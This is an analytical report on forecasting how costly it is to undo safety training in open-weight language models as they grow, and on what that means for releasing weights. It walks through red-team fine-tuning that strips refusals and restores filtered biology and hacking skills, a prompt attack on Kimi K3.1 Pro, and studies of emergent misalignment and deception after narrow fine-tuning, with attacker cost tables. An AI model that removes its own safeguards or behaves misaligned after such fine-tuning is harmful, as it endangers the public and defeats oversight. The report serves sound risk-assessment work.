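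A curve that flattens near 1 avoids this but gives a lower projection. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model scores 0.70. The straight line projects a score of 0.94 at 3 trillion parameters, while an S-shaped logistic curve with the same slope at the starting point projects 0.88. Both may fit the data from small models equally well.

Either way, this projects a score after a fixed dose, not a restoration cost.

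### Suppressed knowledge at 3 trillion parameters

*DETER* measured an actual cost, so its trend can be projected directly. Starting from the 2.09 million tokens needed at 1.03 billion parameters, the projection is

$$T = 2.09 \text{ million} \times \left(\frac{3000}{1.03}\right)^{b}$$

The answer depends almost entirely on which of the four measured sizes are used to estimate the exponent $b$. The dollar figures again assume a chip that costs $2 an hour.

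| Sizes that supply the exponent | Exponent $b$ | Tokens at 3 trillion parameters | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 to 224 million | 0.27 | 18 million | $460 |
| 521 to 1,030 million | 0.41 | 55 million | $1,400 |
| 113 to 1,030 million | 0.76 | 900 million | $22,000 |
| 224 to 521 million | 1.44 | 200 billion | $5 million |

The spread is so wide because the projection extends far beyond the data. The largest model in the experiment is 9 times the size of the smallest, but the target is about 2,900 times the size of the largest. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 2.2. The highest and lowest exponents differ by 1.16, which changes it by a factor of about 11,000.

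Fitting one line to all four points doesn't help much. Ordinary least squares gives an exponent of 0.85 and a forecast of 1.9 billion tokens, with a 95% prediction interval from 3 million to 1.2 trillion. The low end is barely more than the 1-billion-parameter model needed, and the high end is 2% of a pretraining run at 20 tokens per parameter. Even this interval is valid only if the power law holds.

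The projection would also have failed over a much smaller increase in model size. Projecting from the two smallest models gives about 0.59 million tokens for the 521-million-parameter model. It needed 1.58 million, 2.7 times as many, although it is only a little over twice the size of the next smallest model. *DETER* says that its results don't establish that the trend extends to larger models or to truly hazardous knowledge.

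### Family differences and uneven tuning

Bowen and colleagues' regression fits a separate intercept for each model family but one slope for all of them, even though the families' slopes differ. Gemma 2's slope was −0.063 after the first of their two corrections, equal in size to the average slope but opposite in sign. Extending Gemma 2's slope to 3 trillion parameters lowers the predicted score by 0.24 instead of raising it.

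A forecast for one developer's next model therefore needs to reflect how much slopes vary between families. The standard error of 0.020 measures only the uncertainty in the average slope. One of the eight families, Gemma 2, had a slope in the opposite direction, and nobody can tell in advance whether a new family will resemble it. *DETER* covers only one family, so it provides no information about this variation.

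Uneven tuning can also produce a false trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, such as learning rates, and tried to predict the error of larger models. With 4 settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 16, they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but their estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate.

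Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying the same number of settings for every model therefore favors the larger ones.

These experiments concerned pretraining, but fine-tuning attacks may behave the same way. If so, a limited search overstates the restoration cost most for the smallest models, which lowers the measured exponent. Bowen and colleagues' single learning rate may have favored larger models in the same way. Ruling this out requires searching at every size until further tries stop lowering the cost, not just searching equally at each size.

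### When a trend changes form

The best-known scaling laws predict a model's loss, meaning its average error at predicting text. Restoration cost is less directly related to what pretraining optimizes, as are scores on reading or reasoning tests, and those scores change much less regularly with model size.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 such tests from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, improved and then declined, varied too noisily to project, showed no trend, or improved suddenly after a long flat stretch. Sudden improvement is the most troublesome pattern for forecasting because earlier data may contain no sign of it.

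The same test can also show different trends when different research groups use it. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two groups had both used, and three showed different trends. Scores on a common-sense test improved steadily in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's, possibly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. A test of yes-or-no questions seemed to show no trend in one study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range. Restoration studies differ from each other in far more than the number of answer choices, so their trends may disagree too.

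Better metrics only partly solve the problem of extrapolation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the variety of scaling behaviors as a major obstacle and notes that test scores remain hard to predict even with carefully constructed metrics.

The trend in *DETER* may change form in larger models. The paper suggests that a larger model might have enough capacity both to learn medicine from ordinary training text and to satisfy the suppression steps. It raises this possibility for suppression without filtering, but the same could happen with filtering, because filters always miss some documents. If a large enough model can learn medicine from those documents, the cost of restoring the knowledge could stop rising at some untested model size.

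A long projection can be unreliable even when the right form of the curve is known. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues successfully predicted the loss of models about 8 times larger than the ones they fitted. When they projected further, curves fitted to separate samples of runs diverged, though they had agreed near the data. The curves diverged because they had different estimates of the lowest loss a model could ever reach, which data from small models barely constrain.

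A projection's conclusion can depend on the estimate of the lowest possible loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a workable range. One design was better across the sizes they tested, from 4 to 134 million parameters. They then projected the same data to larger models in two ways. When each design could have its own lowest possible loss, the other design eventually overtook the first. When both shared the same limit, the first design stayed ahead.

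Restoration cost can't keep falling indefinitely, because an attacker needs at least one fine-tuning example. A pure power law fitted to a falling cost approaches zero, so it will eventually predict costs that are too low.

Extrapolating from 70 billion to 3 trillion parameters covers 1.6 orders of magnitude, and starting from 1 billion covers 3.5. Lourie and colleagues' successful prediction covered a little less than one order of magnitude and used hundreds of runs.

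### Emergent misalignment as a past test

Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow fine-tuning, shows how a projection from small models would have turned out. Because fine-tuning induces this behavior rather than restoring it, the research tests the forecasting method but provides little evidence about the cost of restoration.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes a 2025 study in which Craig Dickson tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were if anything less misaligned, but the correlation of 0.63 was not significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect. Anyone extrapolating from its results would have predicted little or no misalignment in models of several hundred billion parameters.

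*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* then tested GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then rated the alignment of their answers from 0 to 10. The insecure copy of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 3.7 points lower on average than the secure one. The gap was 2.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.1 for Qwen3-235B. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters, so the projection from small models would have been badly wrong.

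The new trend is not much safer to project. The correlation of 0.67 across 13 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.89. The researchers acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or differences between model families, could be driving it. The size used for GPT-4o, 200 billion parameters, is an outside estimate. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in only one of its two runs.

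The apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters also depends on the training data. Training on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code made all 12 tested models misaligned and raised the correlation with size to 0.90. Medical advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern safety and harm, so small models did not have to generalize as far.

The amount of fine-tuning also affects whether a trend with model size appears. The full run on insecure code lasted about 40 steps. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task but showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment appeared even later in the other open models, so an experiment stopped at step 8 would have found no trend with size.

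A broader set of tests found no clear relationship with model size. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination. They used a scale from 0 (no change from before fine-tuning) to 1 (the worst possible result).

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
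|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between model size and shift is about −0.12. The largest and smallest shifts may have causes other than susceptibility. Ministral 3 lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so it may have received weaker fine-tuning.

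The largest model here has 70 billion parameters, so these results don't contradict a rise above 200 billion. They do show that differences between model families can outweigh any effect of size within this range. The choice of behavior also matters, since Gemma 4's average shift was only 0.08 but its shift for deception was 0.43.

### Whether parameter count is the right variable

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, and Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* measures model size by total parameters. If it counted only the parameters used for each token, the 70-billion-parameter Llama models would be the largest open models in the study, and the threshold at 200 billion would disappear.

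The choice between counting all of a model's parameters and counting only those used for each token affects the projection for refusals just as much. Suppose a model has 3 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token. If the smaller number is the one that matters, Bowen and colleagues' slope would add about 0.02 to the score of a 70-billion-parameter model, rather than the 0.24 projected from the total.

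Parameter count can also be a proxy for other variables that change with it. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the two most recently released models had the smallest shifts, although release date didn't explain the rest of the ranking. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that started out better aligned lost more of their alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, regardless of size. Cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default also shrank GPT-4o's gap from 2.4 points to 0.6, a change similar to the difference between a very large model and a medium one.

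Researchers could plot restoration cost against pretraining loss instead of parameter count, which would avoid the question of which parameters to count. Lourie and colleagues (2025) point out that two models with the same loss tend to get similar test scores even if they differ in size and in how much text they trained on.

Loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues found that, on one reading test, which of two pretraining datasets looked better depended on whether loss was measured on web text or program code. In their 2026 experiments, they rely on loss only when every model has the same pretraining data, and they warn that small experiments have limited power to predict the effects of changing that data. Models from different developers have different pretraining data, and *DETER*'s method works by changing it.

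### What a defensible forecast would need

A good forecast needs several model families, each tested at several sizes with the same attacks and a thorough search for the best settings. Without these, researchers can't estimate how much the exponent varies between families. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work suggests that a few widely spaced sizes are more useful than many close together. It also shows that errors at the smallest and largest sizes tilt the fitted line most. This matters for *DETER*, because its largest model received weaker suppression than the others.

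Researchers should hold out some model sizes in advance, because they can always find a curve that fits after the fact. They could fit the trend on models of up to 70 billion parameters, publish a prediction for 405 and 671 billion, and only then attack those larger models. Lourie and colleagues did this on a small scale by reserving their 268-million-parameter model for the final test. No published study of restoration costs seems to have done the same.

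The forecast also needs an interval that covers every important source of error, including differences between model families, between repeated training runs and between plausible curves. Domingues and colleagues' intervals are narrow (0.213 to 0.225 for the larger Gemma 3 model) because they cover only the choice of test questions. The researchers say the intervals leave out variation between fine-tuning runs.

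A forecast should state the range of model sizes it applies to. About ten times the largest measured model is a reasonable limit, given how far Lourie and colleagues could predict. Measuring larger models improves a forecast much more than refining the exponent on small ones. To forecast the cost at 3 trillion parameters to within a factor of 3 from an exact measurement at 1 billion, researchers would need to know the exponent to within about 0.14. If the exact measurement were at 671 billion, an error of 0.73 in the exponent would be acceptable.

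This is feasible for refusals because open models of that size already exist, and fine-tuning them on a few hundred examples takes little compute compared with training them. For suppression during pretraining, someone would have to pretrain a new model at each size. At 20 tokens per parameter, each tenfold increase in size takes a hundred times as much compute, so only a large developer could do this for much larger models.

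*DETER*'s four data points are too few to support a forecast even for models of about 10 billion parameters, the largest size the tenfold limit allows. The same least-squares fit predicts 15 million tokens at 10 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 1 million to 220 million.

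## How frontier models differ and what has been measured on them

Even a reliable trend would apply to frontier models only if they resembled larger versions of the models that researchers have tested. Frontier developers change much more than the number of parameters. One way to write the problem is

$$T = d \times aN^b$$

where $aN^b$ is the cost in tokens that the trend predicts, and $d$ is a multiplier for every other difference in how developers make frontier models. If $d$ is 10, the true cost is ten times the forecast. If $d$ changes as models grow, it changes the exponent too. For example, if each tenfold increase in size comes with new training methods that double the cost, the exponent across frontier models is about $b + 0.3$.

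No published study seems to have measured $d$, and the known differences could push it in either direction.

### More reinforcement learning

Recent models get much more reinforcement learning than most of the models in restoration experiments did. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes extensive reinforcement learning in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), this training used substantially more post-training compute and covered hundreds of subject areas.

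More post-training could raise the cost of restoring a suppressed behavior, either by weakening the model's tendency to revert to pretrained behavior or by eventually erasing the suppressed behavior. But it may do little to erase compliance with harmful requests, because most post-training exercises abilities that are also used in harmful answers, such as coding and carrying out long tasks.

To count as restoration, an attack also has to preserve what reinforcement learning added to the model. Training on a few hundred written answers might damage the model's ability to reason at length. The attacker would then need reinforcement learning too, which is harder to set up. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to remove gpt-oss's refusals and largely kept its reasoning ability, but they don't show that simpler fine-tuning would have failed. They also point to public "uncensored"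 versions of other open models, including some based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

### Filtered training data

In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering made some knowledge hard to restore. Whether it does the same in a frontier model depends on how thoroughly the developer filters.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but was trained without the cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no visible effect.

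That is not very surprising, since a model can learn most of a subject from half the usual number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every document on their subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the results of filtering may depend on how developers do it. It adds that model documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered. Without that figure, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is a weak reason to raise a forecast.

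### Distillation

Some developers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable. The article treats K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation, possibly because a model trained this way learns little about subjects the stronger model refuses to discuss.

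Distillation could make a skill harder to restore if the student never fully learned it. This effect is probably small for skills that ordinary web text covers, since the student usually goes through pretraining too. Distillation could also make compliance easier to restore. A student that copies its teacher's refusals may learn a few stock phrases, and Huang and colleagues found that models trained on repetitive refusals lost their safety faster.

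Distillation can also distort the trend if developers use it only for the smaller models in a family, as Bowen and colleagues suspected had happened with Gemma 2.

### Mixtures of experts

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of them belong to 896 small networks, called experts, of which the model uses 16 at a time. If nearly all the parameters are in the experts, the model uses about 50 billion for each token. The computation for fine-tuning on 1 million tokens would then cost about 40 cents on the $2-an-hour chip assumed earlier. Counting all 2.8 trillion parameters would raise the estimate to $23.

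An attacker still has to store every expert. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. For a model this large, getting access to the hardware and knowing how to use it may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

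But only one of those attackers has to succeed. Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

A mixture-of-experts design could also change how many examples an attacker needs, because each token trains only the experts that process it. There is no evidence yet that this gives much protection. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the two open models that became misaligned in both training runs were mixtures of experts.

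### Safeguards outside the weights

Companies that run closed models add filters and monitors that check requests and answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This estimate is for getting past the whole service, so it doesn't measure the cost of restoring a behavior in the model alone.

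Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can easily disable these safeguards. The safeguards should therefore not raise the forecast cost of restoring suppressed behaviors in models whose weights are released or stolen. They might even justify a lower forecast, because a company whose filters stop most harmful requests has less reason to make the model itself hard to retrain.

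### What outsiders cannot test

Outside researchers can freely alter a model only if its developer has released the weights, and released models tend to lag behind the frontier in ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. The Decoder reports a UK government estimate of four to seven months.

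Waiting solves the problem of the lag, but outsiders can still test only the models that developers choose to release. A developer may hold back a model because it would be dangerous without its refusals, and outsiders then never get to measure restoration cost on the models where it matters most.

Published tests may be selected in the same way. Wallace and colleagues' results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. If the altered model had been dangerous, OpenAI might have published neither the model nor the test.

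Having the weights also isn't enough to find a trend. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot hasn't disclosed the size of Kimi K3's training data or how it collected the data. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate the restoration cost as a share of pretraining or train smaller models the same way for comparison.

Government capability tests show what models can do, but not how much training it would take to change them. For example, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models with such skills.

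Developers could supply the missing figures, because they already make versions of their closed models that don't refuse. Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's o3 for comparison, and they trained o4-mini to stop refusing with the same mix of data they used on gpt-oss. They report how these versions scored but not how much training it took to produce them. A helpful-only model may also never have learned to refuse, in which case the amount of training it took would not show how much is needed to restore a suppressed behavior.

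### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss was released in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues' main experiment simulated an attack on a near-final copy of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. The simulated attacker had technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods.

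Researchers first removed the model's refusals. After more reinforcement learning, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The training settings needed only mild adjustment.

They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology by training it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from an outside group, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, another open model. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and from browsing.

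Training the model on 264 hacking exercises improved its hacking very little. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In simulated networks, every model failed every task without hints. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of the failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a good approach.

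According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data, better tools or further pretraining on the removed documents might have produced a more capable model.

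The test shows that a budget in the millions of dollars is enough to remove refusals from a model of this size, which gives a loose upper bound on the restoration cost. The true cost is probably far lower, since that budget was meant to cover the whole attack, including the training in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much data or compute it took to remove the refusals.

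They also concentrated on the larger gpt-oss model rather than the smaller one, which has about 20 billion parameters. Removing the refusals from both and recording how much training each needed would have given a first estimate of the scaling exponent for recent models.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published a test like this before release. Tse and colleagues call such testing a necessary step, but in November 2026 they still used the gpt-oss study as their example. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write their framework, let security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues don't mention adversarial fine-tuning in their account of that release.

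### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. With nearly 3 trillion parameters, it is about as large as the stand-in frontier model in the earlier projections. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills.

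Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still improved on K3 by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 points for the version that kept the material. General training in coding and long tasks probably supplied most of that skill, much as general progress did for Marosi and Antal's chess models. This explanation would also fit the gpt-oss test, in which general weaknesses limited the model more than a lack of hacking knowledge did.

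The removal may also be incomplete. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so if Moonshot filtered only the data for that further training, whatever K3 had already learned about hacking is still in the weights.

Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin mentions a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. Restoring it might take little training, because the model already solves most of the tasks and has the general abilities that the rest require. But Wallace and colleagues' 264 exercises hardly improved gpt-oss, so finding enough good training tasks could cost an attacker more than the compute.

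Many attackers would have little reason to try restoring K3.1 Pro, because the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already outscores the released version on this test. A fully restored K3.1 Pro would score only 4.8 points higher than V4.1-Flash.

Refusals are a separate safeguard. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% without retraining the model. An attacker who only wants compliance therefore does not need to pay for fine-tuning.

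Moonshot could measure how many tokens of fine-tuning it takes to restore the hacking skill by training the released model until it solves 90.5% of the tasks, as the version trained with the hacking material does. That version is close to an ideal control because it has the skill and is otherwise similar to the released model. One measurement would not establish a trend, but it would come from a model about 2,700 times the size of the largest one in *DETER*.

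## What each trend would imply for releasing weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually needs to know only whether restoring the suppressed behaviors would cost more than a likely attacker could spend, at release and for as long as the model remains worth misusing.

### The decision rule

Consider one attacker with a budget $B$. Let $R$ be the restoration cost, and let $A$ be the cost of the cheapest other route to the same dangerous ability, such as altering a different open-weight model or training a new one. Publishing the weights puts that ability within the attacker's reach only if

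$$R \le B < A$$

If $R$ exceeds the attacker's budget, the attacker can't afford to undo the safeguards in the weights. If $A$ is within the budget, the attacker could have obtained the ability without the release, which at most makes it cheaper. If the budget lies between $R$ and $A$, safety training gives no protection against this attacker, and the developer should judge the model as if it had never learned to refuse.

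Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can at best make undoing them too burdensome. How burdensome it has to be depends on $B$.

The safeguards also have to keep working, because a developer can't recall the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

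Meanwhile, attacks improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If restoration costs fell as fast, a model that cost $10 million to restore at release would cost $1 million a little over two years later. The alternatives would get cheaper too, and the release would stop adding to the attacker's options once $A$ fell to $B$.

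Once someone shares an altered copy, anyone who downloads it can use it, so the relevant budget is the largest one among people willing to share the result. These people may be hobbyists who don't want to hurt anybody, and they may not even intend to remove the safeguards. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 safe answers, its compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from 3% to 60%.

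### How large a model would have to be

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five classes, using definitions from an earlier study of model theft. The budgets in those definitions are for stealing secrets from an AI company, so they are only a rough guide here. Someone who downloads published weights doesn't have to break in and can spend the whole budget on fine-tuning.

To see what a trend would mean for each class, start from Lermen and colleagues' figure of $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. If the dollar cost follows the computation, it passes a budget $B$ at a model size of

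$$N_B = 70 \text{ billion} \times \left(\frac{B}{200}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

where $b$ is the scaling exponent for tokens. Reaching $1 million takes a 5,000-fold rise in cost. If the number of tokens stays flat, the model has to be 5,000 times larger. If tokens rise with an exponent of 0.76, as in *DETER*, it has to be about 126 times larger.

| Attacker | Budget | Size needed if $b = 0$ | Size needed if $b = 0.76$ |
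|---|---|---|---|
| One amateur working for several days | $1,000 | 350 billion | 175 billion |
| One capable professional working for several weeks | $10,000 | 3.5 trillion | 650 billion |
| Ten experienced professionals working for several months | $1 million | 350 trillion | 8.8 trillion |
| 100 specialists with state support working for a year | $10 million | 3,500 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 1,000 specialists from a leading state working for years | $1 billion | 350,000 trillion | 450 trillion |

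This extrapolation is an illustration, not a forecast. It combines the cost of restoring compliance with an exponent measured for suppressed medical knowledge in models of about a billion parameters or less. There is no evidence that refusals follow that exponent.

The starting figure is also probably too high by now. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most of the refusals from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model in 20 training steps of 16 examples each, on a machine with eight chips. If that took an hour, it would cost $16 at $2 per chip-hour. From that starting point, the cost wouldn't reach $1 million until about 215 trillion parameters, even with an exponent of 0.76. But the model Dombrowski and colleagues altered still refused a fifth of requests about biological weapons, whereas Lermen and colleagues got nearly total compliance.

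Mixtures of experts would raise these sizes further. By the earlier estimate, even Kimi K3 takes less computation per token to fine-tune than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### When the trend would change the decision

From the same starting point, the cost for a model of 3 trillion parameters is about $1,300 if the token exponent is −0.5, $8,600 if it is zero and $149,000 if it is 0.76. All three are within the budget of a ten-person criminal group.

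A developer worried about such a group would therefore make the same decision whether the cost trend is falling, flat or rising. A lone professional with $10,000 could afford to restore the behavior under a falling or flat trend, so those two trends also lead to the same decision. A rising trend would make it too expensive for this attacker, but only until someone with more money shared an altered copy.

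A rising trend helps only if the cost exceeds the attacker's budget before the model's dangerous ability becomes serious. Suppose the ability becomes serious at 3 trillion parameters, and the developer wants protection against an attacker with $1 million. With the exponent of 0.76, the cost reaches $1 million at 8.8 trillion parameters. Every model between those sizes would be dangerous and affordable to alter, and stronger safeguards in later models would not protect the ones already released.

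The range of sizes at which a model is dangerous but the cost of restoring its suppressed behaviors is too low to deter attackers probably widens over time. Better training gives smaller models abilities that once required large ones, which lowers the size at which models become dangerous. Better attacks reduce the cost of restoration at every size, so a model has to be larger before that cost is a deterrent.

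Developers may gain more by raising the cost of restoration directly than by waiting for larger models to raise it. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that restoring filtered knowledge takes tens of thousands of dollars' worth of text. If they are right, the cost already exceeds the lone professional's budget, though not the criminal group's.

A developer who releases a model because $R$ exceeds $B$ needs a lower bound on $R$, but published attacks give only upper bounds. Even the kind of formal guarantee that *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* examines would cover only a named family of attacks. A guarantee about total compute would also have to count any preparation before training starts. Some guarantees might hold only on average across many possible training runs, which isn't enough for a single release that no one can reverse.

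### Growing risk at a flat cost

A flat trend means that an attacker gets a more capable model for about the same effort. Dombrowski and colleagues provide the clearest example in their Safety Gap Toolkit, where they trained every model on the same 51 harmful examples for between 4 and 24 steps.

The number of training steps showed no consistent trend among the Qwen models. Among the Llama models, it rose from 10 at 1 billion parameters to 20 at 405 billion. These counts don't measure the cost of restoring a behavior, because the researchers chose a learning rate for each model and stopped when further training no longer helped, rather than at a set level of compliance. Still, a doubling over a 405-fold increase in size doesn't suggest a steep rise.

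In their biology results for the Llama models, usable ability is accuracy multiplied by compliance:

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Compliance after fine-tuning | Usable ability before | Usable ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
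| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Usable ability after fine-tuning doubled from the smallest model to the largest, and greater knowledge accounts for a little more than half of the increase. Editing the weights directly, without any training, gives a cleaner comparison because compliance was nearly the same at both sizes, 98% at 8 billion parameters and 99% at 70 billion. Usable ability still rose from 0.73 to 0.81, almost entirely because of the larger model's greater knowledge.

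The results before fine-tuning show why a developer shouldn't base a release decision on tests of the finished model alone. With its safeguards in place, the 405-billion-parameter model looked about as safe as the 3-billion-parameter one.

Once the weights are public, the altered model's score matters more than the safety gap (the difference between the last two columns), because the gap can widen when the original model gets safer. Between the Qwen models of 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the altered models' scores rose from 0.53 to 0.77, while the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.60. More than half of the gap's growth came from the larger original model complying less often.

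These scores are only a proxy for real danger. The accuracy questions are harmless and multiple-choice, and a model that picks the right answer may still give poor instructions for carrying out an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested only two model families with ordinary safety training.

### The case for release

A developer may have good reasons to publish a model's weights even if cheap fine-tuning can remove its refusals. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and other organizations, argues that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one provider and let small organizations build on advanced models. It also argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer missed.

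The letter concedes that modified copies of a released model are hard to trace. But it points out that closed models carry risks too, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders can't see.

Releasing weights benefits research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

The defensive benefit of releasing weights depends on what defenders need. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes supporting tasks as the most credible near-term uses of open models. These include drafting software patches, filtering possible flaws and analyzing private code that a company can't send to an outside service. However, a cheap model can raise costs by producing more false alarms for people to check. Many of these tasks may not need a frontier model, in which case developers could provide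 much of the benefit by releasing less dangerous models.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied to the letter in July 2026. It agreed about access, competition and customer control, and said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. But it doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense takes years to build. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, so the balance could easily differ between biology and software. A developer would then need to judge each dangerous ability separately rather than make a single decision about openness.

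Safeguards outside the model can also limit the harm. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that many harms depend on where and how people deploy a model as well as on the model. An attacker can switch off filters that come with the weights, but not protections that other people run, such as patched software or a supplier's checks on orders for dangerous materials.

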